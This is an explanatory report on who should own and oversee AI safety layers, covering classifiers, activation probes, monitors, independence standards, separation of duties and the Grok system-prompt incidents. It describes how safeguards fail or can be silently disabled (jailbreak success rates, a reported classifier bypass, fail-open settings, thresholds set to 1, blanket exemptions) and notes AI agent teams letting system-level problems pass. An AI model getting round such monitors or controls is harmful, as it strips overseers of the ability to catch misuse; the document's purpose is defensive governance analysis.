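# Who should own an AI system's safety layers: separate teams or the teams that build the models

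## Safety layers and what it means to own one

AI companies that sell access to large language models usually add safety layers instead of relying on the model alone to refuse harmful requests. These layers, which engineers also call guardrails, are components outside the model's own training that block, flag or record harmful inputs, outputs or actions. Most are classifiers, which are models, usually much smaller than the one they guard, that score how likely a text or an action is to break a rule. Safety layers have their own training data, error rates and running costs, so somebody in the company has to look after them. That could be the team that trains the main model, the team that turns it into a product, or a separate team that does neither. Choosing among these teams requires a fairly exact understanding of what the layers do and what looking after them involves.

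### One request, from prompt to account

Suppose a programmer pastes the source code of a web server into a chat window and asks the model to find a security flaw and demonstrate how an attacker would use it. That request could come from a company checking its own server or from someone planning to break into it.

An input classifier reads the request before the main model answers. It has only the user's words and perhaps the earlier conversation. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes two common ways to make one. Engineers can prompt an ordinary language model to judge whether a text is harmful, which is quick to set up but expensive to run on every request. Or they can train a dedicated classifier, which takes longer to develop but costs less to run. If the classifier's score passes a set threshold, the system can refuse the request, flag it for a person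 to review, or send it somewhere else. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notified the user. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a first filter that only picks out conversations about biology or cybersecurity and passes them to a slower monitor for judgement.

If the request gets through, the main model may still decline it, because the model-building team trained it to refuse certain things. That refusal comes from the model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the network, so it counts as safety training rather than a safety layer.

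As the model processes the request it produces further numbers at every step, its activations, which normally serve the computation and then disappear. An activation classifier, or probe, reads them. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, give the arithmetic that Google DeepMind worked with. For the simplest kind of probe it comes to this:

$$\text{flag the request if}\quad \sigma\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^{\top}x_j + b\right) > \tau$$

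Here $x_j$ is the list of activations at the $j$-th of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words). The numbers $w$ and $b$ come from training on labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests. The function $\sigma$ converts the result into a score between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the threshold. Since the main model has already computed every $x_j$, the probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues' best probes performed about as well as a prompted language model at less than a ten-thousandth of the price, though they did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

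How engineers connect a probe determines what it can do. *Undercurrent* (2026), which presents a tool for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can abort an answer midway, from asynchronous ones, which only observe. OpenAI's version interrupts the answer when the activations look suspicious. The system stops sending text to the user while a second check examines the content, then either blocks the answer or resumes it.

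An output classifier reads the model's answer, often while the model is still writing it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that reading only the answer is a weakness, because an answer can look harmless until one reads the question. Anthropic therefore replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads both sides of the exchange. In red-teaming, where testers deliberately attack a system, successful attacks fell by more than half, but the new classifier needed 50 percent more computing. The company then reduced the computing needed by adding a lightweight probe that passes only suspicious exchanges to the classifier.

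Some models can run commands or move files. For these models, OpenAI adds a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning alongside its actions and can pause or end the conversation. The monitor runs while the model works, and OpenAI concedes that a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes.

Other misuse only shows over time. A reviewer can learn little from one request about a web server, but much more if the same account asks about forty different companies' servers. Software or people can look for such patterns later, but only if the company stores the conversations. With Fable 5, Anthropic began to retain all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, including that of business customers. Later review cannot undo an answer, but it can supply examples for the next version of a classifier and lead to action against the account. OpenAI's options range from extra monitoring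 and stricter blocking to loss of access to biology or cybersecurity capabilities, suspension and a ban.

### What only the model builders can change

The Frontier Model Forum sorts protective measures by how they work, and its categories show which ones change the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data and training the model to refuse both affect the weights, while classifiers, probes and controls on who may use the model do not. Anthropic, for example, sells one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is for everyone, and Claude Mythos, with some of those safeguards lifted, is for vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November versions in the same terms. A company can evidently add a layer, or remove it for one group of customers, without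 changing the model.

Refusals are harder to change because that requires training the model further, which only the model-building team can do. A safeguards team, which writes usage rules and builds and runs safety layers, can propose what the model should refuse, supply training examples, and measure the results. But the model-building team decides whether to include those examples in the next training run and how much weight to give them relative to the run's other goals.

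That puts much of a system's safety outside a separate team's control. On one set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, prompts that try to get around a model's refusals, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent, against 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models were tested without their production safety layers, so no outside layer produced the difference. The comparison favors Astra because the attackers had aimed their prompts at earlier models, but half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so some of the gain is probably real. Outside layers can matter as much. Anthropic's first generation of constitutional classifiers, which learn from a written set of rules, cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86 percent on an unguarded model to 4.4 percent. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) cautions that monitoring cannot replace a well-aligned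 model as capabilities grow.

Probes also make a separate team depend on the builders. A text classifier can in principle guard any model, but a probe must be trained for a specific one because activation patterns differ between models. OpenAI, for example, trains and tunes its activation classifiers separately for each model. Whoever makes a probe needs access to the model's internals before its release, and again for every new version.

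Ownership of a few controls can be divided. OpenAI trained Astra with a second, stricter refusal boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts that look risky. Only the model's builders could add that boundary, but someone else could decide which users it applies to.

### Eight parts of ownership

The owner of a safety layer, then, does not control everything that keeps a model from doing harm. Even within the layer, ownership covers at least eight rights and duties, which a company can assign to different people.

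1. *Writing the policy.* Someone puts into words what the layer should catch. For Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic published four categories, running from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging.
2. *Building.* Someone gathers the data, trains the classifier and connects it to the product. The builder can even sit outside the company: OpenAI (2025) uses a classifier from the child-protection organisation Thorn in its efforts against child sexual abuse material.
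3. *Setting the threshold.* A lower $\tau$ means fewer misses (harmful requests that pass) and more false positives (harmless requests that the layer blocks or flags). Kramár and colleagues chose theirs by minimising a weighted combination of the two error rates, with the heaviest weight on false positives in unrelated, harmless traffic. The mathematics does not supply those weights. A person has to.
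4. *Releasing.* Someone decides when a new version starts to act on live traffic.
5. *Testing.* Someone measures the errors and attacks the layer to find its gaps.
6. *Disabling.* Someone can switch the layer off, for everybody or for a group such as Mythos customers. This right can hide in a settings file. With *Undercurrent*, engineers can specify in advance whether a probe that breaks down lets requests through ("fail-open") or stops them ("fail-closed").
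7. *Funding.* Layers need staff and computing power. Anthropic's first constitutional classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7 percent; their successors add about 1 percent.
8. *Answering for failures.* Someone has to explain a serious miss or a flood of false positives, repair the layer and bear the consequences.

Setting a classifier's policy, building the classifier and choosing its threshold are separate tasks, though all three affect what gets blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difference. The company had launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked. Over several weeks, its staff rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from internal and external experts, produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally flagged harmful and dual-use research. Biology requests diverted to a weaker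 model fell by about 85 percent. Raising the threshold could also have cut that number, but the classifier would have missed more of the research it was meant to catch. A team that controls only the threshold is limited to this cruder method.

Building, funding, testing and answering for a safety layer can fall to different groups, as happened with Fable 5's cybersecurity classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company doubled the number of people working on these safeguards in the month before launch by transferring staff from other teams, so whoever ordered the transfer controlled part of the funding. Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards, which in effect made them testers. After the US government learned of their report and imposed export controls, Anthropic withdrew the model from all users for almost three weeks, though it considered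 the bypass minor. Anthropic trained a new classifier in consultation with the government, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and new safeguards. The new classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocked more harmless coding requests, a tradeoff the company accepted. In June 2026, one could fairly name Anthropic's safeguards staff as the classifier's builders, its leadership as funders, and a government office as one of the testers, while the company as a whole answered for the failure.

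Scattering the parts of ownership among teams can make a system less safe. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of AI agents in which one manager and eight coders built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the team's program scored 59 percentage points lower at catching sepsis cases than a program built by a single agent. The agents kept to their own modules and let problems with the whole system pass. Having them review one another's work did not reliably help, but combining a written safety specification with one agent in charge of safety, who had authority to change any file, did. This is weak evidence about companies, because the study tested AI agents rather than people and the gap was only about one and five points on two less capable models. It is at least a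 reason to name someone to hold the eighth part, however a company divides the other seven.

### The teams and what they answer for

AI companies seldom publish the targets they set for their staff, so outsiders mostly have to infer what a team's managers reward from the team's job. The model-building team is accountable for the model's capability and for finishing it on schedule. The product team turns the model into a service and is accountable for use and revenue. The safeguards team is accountable for misuse it fails to stop and, to a degree that probably varies between companies, for harmless requests it blocks. It most resembles the trust-and-safety teams at online platforms, which set and enforce rules against abuse.

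Other people work alongside these three. Red-teamers, some of them employees and others contractors, attack the system. Investigators study real cases of abuse, and at OpenAI they also supply difficult examples for testing the monitors. The people who approve a launch sit above them. For Astra, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group used an internal report about the safeguards to make a recommendation, and the company's leadership decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

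The product side's stake in the threshold is the easiest to see from outside. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a routing company, reported that users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because its safeguards kept interrupting them. In the update Axios was covering, Anthropic promised some users roughly 60 percent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. This shows that a false positive can cost a company business, and the people who answer for revenue will notice that cost sooner than they notice a miss. It doesn't prove that a product team prevailed over a safeguards team, since Anthropic had said in June that it was starting out cautious and would refine the safeguards later.

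The same team need not own all eight parts. Building a probe requires the model-building team's cooperation, but the written policy, the threshold and the off switch have no such technical dependence on that team. The question is which of the eight parts, if any, should belong to someone outside the model-building and product teams.

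## What makes a team independent

A safeguards team is independent when the model builders control none of its management, budget or methods. A team with its own name and manager can still depend on the builders for nearly everything. Its manager may report to the head of research, its computing budget may come out of the training budget, and its engineers may test a classifier on examples that the builders picked. Software engineers worked out what each kind of independence involves long before companies sold language models, mostly for software whose failure could kill someone.

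### Management, money and methods

Their definitions come from IEEE 1012, a standard for verification and validation from the engineers' association IEEE. Verification means checking that software meets the requirements its makers set, and validation means checking that it solves the right problem for its users. An annex to an earlier edition (IEEE, 2005) names three conditions that make this work independent. A newer edition (IEEE, 2025) has replaced that edition, but the three conditions also appear in guidance from NASA, the US space agency.

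Managerial independence means that an organisation separate from both the developers and the project's managers is responsible for the checking. That organisation chooses which parts of the software to examine, how and when. It sends its findings to the developers and the project's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. For a classifier, the testers would decide which attacks to try, and the company's leadership would hear of a serious miss at the same time as the team whose launch it might delay.

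Financial independence means that someone other than the developers controls the testers' budget. IEEE worries that developers who run into trouble would otherwise spend the testers' money on fixing the product, leaving the tests unfinished.

Technical independence requires testers who did not help write the software and who form their own view of the problem it should solve. They also use their own test tools, or check any they share with the developers, because an error in a shared tool can hide an error in the software. For a classifier, the most dangerous shared tool is probably the set of labelled examples. If the builders wrongly labelled a whole family of harmful chemistry questions as harmless, and the testers reuse those labels, the classifier will let the questions through and the test will count every miss as correct.

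Few arrangements meet all three conditions in full. IEEE grades the five most common ones:

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | An organisation that the main contractor selects and supervises | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
| Integrated | A separate organisation that works beside the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
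| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who wrote the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, who mainly check that colleagues follow procedure | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

A safeguards team inside an AI company starts out as the internal form, which is less independent than IEEE suggests for the most serious risks. The standard sorts software into four levels by how bad an error's consequences could be and how likely they are. Software whose errors could cost lives falls in one of the top two levels even when the chance is small, and for those levels IEEE suggests the modified or classical form. A classifier that guards against help with biological weapons seems to belong in those levels. However, the annex is non-binding guidance and was written with conventional software in mind.

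NASA applies the conditions to its most important projects. According to *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, a page from an older version of NASA's engineering handbook, independent verification is required for human spaceflight projects and for projects that cost more than $1 billion or carry significant radioactive material. Some cheaper missions qualify because of their importance, and the agency's chief of safety and mission assurance can add others. A dedicated NASA facility does the checking, and the agency funds and manages it separately from the project. A project that wants an exemption must write a request with its local safety office. A board of advisers considers the request, and the safety chief makes the decision, which NASA says is to protect against pressures within the project. According to a review from National Academies Press, large changes close to a critical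 deadline call for more checking, but the same deadline and a tight budget pressure managers to cut it.

Under NASA's handbook, a project that qualifies for verification should either pay for the work itself or seek a waiver if NASA lacks the money. If the project pays its own examiners, it regains some of the financial control over them that the rule was supposed to remove.

A technically independent verification team decides for itself where the risks are and sets its priorities accordingly. Under NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the team asks whether the software will do what it should, whether it will avoid doing what it shouldn't, and how it will respond under adverse conditions. These would be sensible questions about a classifier too. As evidence that a fresh view helps, NASA points out that problems in the Space Shuttle and the International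 Space Station were discovered well into operations, although the agency's best engineers had worked on both. That's plausible, but it is the programme's own account of its usefulness, and it includes no comparison with similar projects that had no independent verification.

NASA's verifiers also differ from a safeguards team because they examine software that other people wrote, while a safeguards team usually builds the safeguards itself.

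### Access to information

A team could meet all three conditions and still know too little to be useful, so access to information is a fourth condition, though IEEE's annex does not list it separately. NASA has its verifiers settle access in advance, in a plan for each project that records which proprietary or classified information they may see, what data they will exchange with the developer, and how they will access the developer's document and issue-tracking systems.

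*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sorts the relevant information into four kinds. Structural information includes policies and organisation charts, and procedural information includes system documentation and the design of controls. Operational information comes from incident records, internal tests and interviews with staff. Technical information means logs, code, model evaluations and monitoring systems. Someone auditing a safety layer could learn a good deal from the first three kinds, but someone building an activation classifier also needs technical information. A right to see the model on request is of little use if access comes only after launch.

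Access tends to weaken the other conditions. The builders know the model best, so a team that wants to understand it spends time with them and picks up their assumptions. IEEE grades the integrated form as only conditionally independent on the technical side for roughly this reason, since its testers sit in on the developers' reviews. If the builders are the ones who grant access, it also weakens managerial independence, because a team that depends on their goodwill has a reason not to annoy them.

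Financial independence also conflicts with secrecy. A team that doesn't depend on the company's budget is usually outside the company, and every outsider who sees a model's internals adds to the risk of a leak. Gomez and colleagues find this conflict across the ways a company could staff an audit. Employees can work inside the company's existing security but may appear to be checking their own work. An outside firm looks more independent (unless it also sells the company consulting), but the company has to share sensitive material with it or restrict what it can examine. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed arrangement in which an internal head of audit brings in outside specialists but withholds the most sensitive material, so the specialists have to take more on trust. For example, when the evaluation organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it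 relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions about its assumptions rather than on direct inspection of the sensitive evidence.

### The three lines

IEEE's conditions describe the relationship between one team and another. Companies also need a way to divide responsibility for risk across the organisation, and many use the three lines scheme. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, gave the scheme its modern form in 2020. The first line provides the company's products and manages the risks that come with them. The second line provides expertise on those risks and monitors and challenges the first. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of both and reports to the board of directors. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a new version from July 2026, but its core structure has not changed, according to *The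 IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026). The first line designs and operates the controls.

The IIA counts both the first and second lines as part of management and holds that second-line roles are "never fully independent from management", whatever their reporting lines. Only internal audit is fully independent. The board hires and fires its head, approves its plan and resources, and guarantees it access to people and data. To stay independent, auditors make no management decisions and give no assurance about anything they run now or ran recently. If the board wants assurance about such an activity, a qualified third party must provide it.

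*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Jonas Schuett, 2022) assigns an AI developer's staff to three lines. The first is the managers of research and product development, up to the executives in charge of them. The second is risk management, legal and compliance staff. The third is internal audit, perhaps with help from an independent ethics board. Schuett adds that companies should arguably avoid giving second-line duties to their technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

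Schuett places compliance staff in the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply, and in the second if they only support others and cannot make decisions. By the same test, a safeguards team that trains a classifier, sets its threshold and releases it is a first-line owner of that classifier, however separate it is from the model builders, because it makes the decisions and designs and operates the control.

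The team that builds the classifier therefore can't also be the independent check on it. Even a scrupulous team would be judging its own choice of examples, threshold and reading of the policy. Bank supervisors apply a similar rule to the statistical models that banks rely on. Splitting the team into builders and testers helps somewhat, but if both report to the same director, the person who answers for the classifier's failures also controls the people looking for them. The same problem arises when staff change roles. Under the IIA's rule, the employees whom Anthropic transferred to its cybersecurity safeguards before the launch of Fable 5 could not become auditors the next month and vouch for those safeguards.

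A safeguards team can own one safety layer and still check another. The IIA allows one team to hold both first- and second-line roles, and a safeguards team does second-line work when it tests the model's trained refusals, which the model builders own. Whether a safeguards team is independent therefore depends on which component it is checking and which team it is meant to be independent from.

### The case for internal audit

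If neither the model builders nor the safeguards team can vouch for the safety layer, someone else has to. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) argues for giving that job to internal auditors, because the people who evaluate a model during training are often its developers, who want to release it. Companies have promised to pause if their safeguards prove inadequate, but a pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. An auditor who attends meetings, interviews staff and reads documents could tell whether a company is keeping that promise or merely completing the formalities.

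The board, in turn, needs people to inform it about risk, because its non-executive members work part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they oversee. A chief risk officer can report how large a risk is, and the head of audit can report how reliable that estimate is. Schuett also suggests that employees who fear retaliation could take complaints to auditors, because auditors are independent of management and keeping complaints inside the company makes secrets less likely to leak.

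Schuett acknowledges that audits add friction and could delay a release by weeks or months, that senior managers find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, and that few people know both auditing and AI. Gomez and colleagues add that auditors usually review a high-risk area once a year, but they cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so there would be three releases between audits. Findings about classifiers go out of date fastest because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks. Findings about who has the authority to make which decisions last longer and cost less to obtain, but they can miss problems in the technology itself. The credit agency Equifax, for example, had documented its risks and written its incident policies before its 2017 breach, but had not patched known vulnerabilities.

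There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors that Schuett cites, 75 percent of those who knew the scheme said their organisation followed it, yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it works. Internal audit has some support from a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, which found that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. However, the sample was small and the survey measured only perception. Critics complain that second-line staff may see only what the first line chooses to show them, and that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". The second complaint would also apply to the teams of AI agents that Srinivasan and colleagues studied. The three lines provide a good vocabulary for finding conflicts of role, but they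 are not a proven remedy.

### What the law requires

Three laws and codes are relevant to how an AI company might divide these roles, but none requires a separate team to own the safety layers.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, comes closest to prescribing an organisational structure. Its Safety and Security chapter covers the most capable models. The chapter's eighth commitment requires signatories to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm. Oversight goes to a board committee or another suitable independent body. Ownership, the duty to manage the risks, goes to executives who run the activities that create them, such as the head of research or of product, and through them to operational managers. Support and monitoring goes to an executive who does not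 run those activities, such as a chief risk officer. Assurance, which means telling the board whether the whole process is adequate, goes to someone such as a head of internal audit.

These are the three lines with the board above them. Regulators will presume that this arrangement, or a lighter version for smaller companies, is sufficient, but a signatory could try to justify another. Gomez and colleagues note that the Code also leaves companies free to choose who provides the assurance and how. In this report's terms, the Code calls for separate oversight. On ownership it leans, if anything, towards the builders, because its examples of risk owners are the heads of research and product. A safeguards team could run the classifiers under this arrangement, but the head of research would still answer for the model's risks. The Code also has the board ensure that everyone with one of these responsibilities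 gets enough staff, money, information and computing power, which covers two of the four conditions of independence.

Article 41 of the EU's Digital Services Act is stricter about management. It applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large, so it covers an AI company only if one of the company's services is among them. Companies it covers must have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has enough authority and resources to do its work. The head of that function reports directly to the company's management body and can't be dismissed without its prior approval. Compliance officers monitor whether the company identifies and reduces systemic risks, and they organise the yearly independent audit. Article 41 therefore also requires separate oversight,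 but it has no rule on who should build or tune a platform's moderation systems. Compliance officers who did that work themselves would become part of the operations they must be independent of.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires less. Developers of the largest models must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is above $500 million. The framework must describe, among other things, the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries out its own processes, but the company decides what those practices are. It must then follow what it has published. SB 53 also requires an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with reports to officers and directors at least every quarter, which resembles Schuett's idea of auditors as a contact for whistleblowers.

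OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on May 28 to cover specific legal obligations under both the EU Code and SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). It kept its older Preparedness Framework as the basis for how it handles the most serious risks. Section 6 of the new framework assigns responsibility, mostly by naming legal entities. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for complying with SB 53. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU Code, and its board of directors oversees systemic risk for EU purposes.

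That settles who exercises oversight in Europe, but section 6 names no executive, team or auditor for the Code's other three roles. It mentions continuing legal and compliance reviews, which sound like second-line work, and refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for how the company governs deployment. According to the next section, those who may propose changes to the framework include the head of safety systems, the head of preparedness and the chief compliance officer. The legal department runs the process, and two boards or their committees see any material change. An outsider can therefore learn who may propose an amendment to the framework, but not who may change a classifier's threshold. SB 53 does not require that much detail, and OpenAI describes the document as a public summary for the purposes of the Code, so the company may have a fuller allocation of roles that it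 does not publish.

### Three invented cases

Real teams will meet some of the four conditions and miss others, and it matters which. For example, a safeguards team might have a director who reports to the chief executive, its own testers and data, and full access to the model, but rely on the product division to pay for its staff and computing. If the team wants a second round of red-teaming on a new biology classifier in the month before a launch, a product division that is behind schedule can take the processors for its own work. The launch reviewers then see only one clean round of tests, although nobody has overruled the team or suppressed a finding. The team can write the policy and probably build the layer, but the product division in effect decides how thoroughly anyone tests it. NASA pays for verification from outside the project, an arrangement that would fix most of this problem.

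A team with a protected budget and a director outside the builders' control would fully meet IEEE's three conditions even if it could use the model only as a customer does, by sending prompts and reading answers. It could train a text classifier and attack the finished system, and it might find misses that insiders had overlooked. But it could not build an activation classifier. It would also learn about each new model only on the day of release, so the model would launch behind a safety layer tuned for its predecessor. This arrangement is reasonable for an outside tester, but it would serve a team that owns the safety layer poorly.

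In the last case, four engineers sit with the model-building team, attend its meetings and see every saved version of the model in training. But a committee of the board hires their leader, sets their budget and receives their reports directly. This makes them closer to IEEE's integrated form than to its embedded form, which scores lowest on every measure. The embedded form scores low for management and money because the developers control staff and resources, but here the board committee controls both for these engineers. They have excellent access, with some risk of adopting the developers' assumptions.

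Whether the board can rely on a safety team that reports to it depends on the team's work. If the team only tests layers that others have built, its members are much like internal auditors with unusually good access. If they also build the probes, which their access makes tempting, the board learns about the probes from the people who made them. Reporting to the board protects the team from the model builders, but the board would still need someone else to test the probes.

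## Separation of duties in security engineering

Separation of duties is the security engineering rule that nobody should be able to complete a sensitive action alone. It is narrower than independence, which is a property of whole teams, because it applies to one action at a time. A company can follow it without creating a new department, since the second person can be on the same team.

### Where the rule comes from

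A bank's safe-deposit box opens only with two keys, and a nuclear weapon fires only when two people each give the correct command. The computer scientist Roger Needham pointed out in 1973 that computers could use the same arrangement, and a 1975 list of eight design principles for protecting stored information included it as "separation of privilege." When two people each hold one key, a thief can't open the lock by tricking or bribing only one of them, and one careless holder can't open it by accident.

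David Clark and David Wilson turned the idea into a specification for business computing in 1987. They wanted to prevent fraud and error in a company's records, whereas military computer security was mostly about secrecy. Five of their nine rules are certification rules, which people carry out by checking that the system's procedures and permissions are sound. The other four are enforcement rules, which the computer carries out by refusing anything those checks did not approve.

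In a safety layer, the protected record might be the file that holds a classifier's threshold. Under Clark and Wilson's rules, an employee could change that file only through a certified procedure, such as a deployment tool, and only if a list allowed them to use that tool on that file. Someone would have to certify that the list separated duties, and whoever certified the tool could not use it. The tool would record each change in an append-only log.

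Nash and Poland replied that real businesses separate duties in ways that Clark and Wilson's rules don't cover. They examined a commercial product that was widely used to protect financial transactions. It enforced a sensible separation of duties but met neither those rules nor the US government's criteria for secure computers. They also described a dynamic policy, in which a person's permissions depend on what that person has already done. For instance, any of ten engineers might propose or approve a change, but nobody could approve their own.

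*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes separation of duties as control AC-5. Under this control, an organisation identifies and documents the duties that need separating, then sets access rights on its systems to match. NIST says that staff who administer access rights should not also administer audit functions. Someone with both powers could grant themselves a permission, use it and erase the record.

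Related controls in the catalogue call for "dual authorization", meaning approval by two authorised people, before selected commands are run, selected components are changed or audit records are deleted. Under the control on changes, both people are accountable for the change and need enough expertise to judge whether it correctly implements what the organisation approved. A manager who does not understand classifiers would not qualify to approve a change to one. AI companies already use two-person approval for other assets. Anthropic's ASL-3 report, for example, lists two-party authorisation for access to model weights.

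### What a second person can stop

Suppose an engineer means to raise a biology classifier's threshold from 0.50 to 0.55 and types 0.95. The classifier would then block almost nothing, and no error message would appear. A colleague who has to approve the change will probably notice. The benefit is easy to write down:

$$P(\text{bad change goes live}) = P(\text{bad change}) \times P(\text{reviewer misses it} \mid \text{bad change})$$

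As a hypothetical example, if one change in 50 contains a serious mistake and the reviewer misses one in five of those mistakes, one change in 250 goes live with a serious mistake. The protection comes from the reviewer catching mistakes that the author missed. If the reviewer shares the author's misunderstanding or approves everything by habit, nearly every mistake gets through and the second signature adds almost no protection.

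The rule also helps prevent fraud and misuse of stolen accounts. An employee who wanted to sell exemptions from a cybersecurity classifier would need an accomplice, and an attacker with one engineer's password would need a second engineer's. That protection fails if an administrator account can bypass the approval step, so NIST pairs separation of duties with least privilege. Under this principle, each user and program gets only the access its task requires.

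Separation of duties fails when the people involved collude. NIST claims only that separation reduces the risk of malicious activity "without collusion", and suggests rotating the approvers so that pairs don't start to collude. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a framework for managing risk in software supply chains, goes further, saying that separation can prevent collusion, which seems too strong. Separation forces a dishonest employee to find a partner, which is harder and riskier than acting alone, but it can't stop two people who have agreed to collude.

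People can also reach the same bad decision without colluding. Two engineers who are both responsible for a launch date may each sincerely think a higher threshold is fine this week. Separation of duties also gives little protection against a chief executive whom both engineers obey.

Separation of duties does not stop a wrong policy, because the second person checks whether a change matches what the company approved. *Lawsuits allege Musk's Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, a report from Scripps News (2026), covers suits by two state attorneys general against several of Elon Musk's companies over sexualised images from the chatbot Grok. If the headline's allegation is true, the nudity was a product decision, and an engineer checking the code against the company's instructions would have found the code correct.

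### Five actions on a safety layer

NIST lets each organisation choose which actions need two people. For a safety layer, the obvious candidates are actions that can quickly weaken it or hide that someone has weakened it. The table shows one workable way to assign five of these actions.

| Action | Who may propose | Who must approve | Who carries it out | Who reviews it later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
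| Change a threshold | Safeguards or product staff | A second person who understands the classifier and has seen both error rates | The deployment system, after it records the approval | Testers who did not train the classifier |
| Edit a system prompt | Product or model-building staff | A second engineer, plus safeguards staff if the edit affects a safety rule | The deployment system | Monitoring staff, who compare the live text with the approved text |
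| Add an exempt customer | Sales or product staff | Safeguards staff who have verified the customer | Account administrators | Someone outside sales, who rechecks the whole list at set intervals |
| Disable a classifier | The engineer on call or the product team | A safeguards lead who did not make the request | Operations staff | People who took no part in the decision |
| Delete logs | Privacy or legal staff | Two people whose own actions the logs do not record | Log administrators, who hold no power over access rights | Internal audit, from a separate record of deletions |

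In the first two rows, software makes the change, and it should refuse any change without a recorded approval. It should also confirm that the version going live is the approved one, because an engineer could otherwise get approval for a harmless edit and then alter it. NIST recommends using cryptographic checksums, which are short codes computed from a file's contents. If anyone alters the file after approval, its checksum will no longer match that of the approved version.

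The actions overlap, so if one is less protected than the rest, people can use it to get around the controls on the others. Setting a threshold to 1, the highest possible score, disables the classifier, although the log will show only a changed number. Exempting every customer has the same effect, as does a "fail-open" setting of the kind *Undercurrent* offers if the classifier then crashes. If a company requires two signatures to disable a classifier but only one to tune it, one signature is enough to disable it in practice. NIST warns more generally that violations of separation can span several systems, so organisations should consider all of them together when they set the policy.

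Logs need extra protection because every later review depends on them. Administrators with broad access can switch off recording or change the records of their own actions. NIST's remedies include storing logs on a separate system, writing them to write-once media, and giving some privileged users read-only access.

### The changes to Grok's system prompt

Two incidents at xAI, the company that makes Grok, show what happens when one person can complete one of these actions alone. Both involved the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places before every conversation. A system prompt does more than enforce safety rules, but as with a threshold, an employee can change it in seconds, without retraining anything, and affect every user at once.

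In February 2025 users noticed that Grok's prompt included an instruction to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, reported xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin's explanation that an employee had made the change, thinking it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". The company reversed it once people pointed it out. Babuschkin added that Musk had not been involved, and that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't yet absorbed xAI's culture.

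On this account, one person proposed, approved and made the change, and members of the public reviewed it online. Babuschkin considered this a success ("the system is working as it should") and was glad that xAI kept its prompts open. Openness led to a quick correction, but only after the instruction had affected users' answers. It also worked because the instruction was a sentence anybody could read. Few outsiders would notice if a classifier's threshold moved from 0.5 to 0.6. Blaming the employee's grasp of company culture also doesn't explain why a newcomer could edit the live prompt alone.

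The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. Newsday (2025) interviewed Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who had tested Grok with a photo from a dog show and received a reply on the same subject. Chatbot answers normally vary, but these made nearly identical points each time, so Golbeck concluded that someone had written the response into Grok's instructions.

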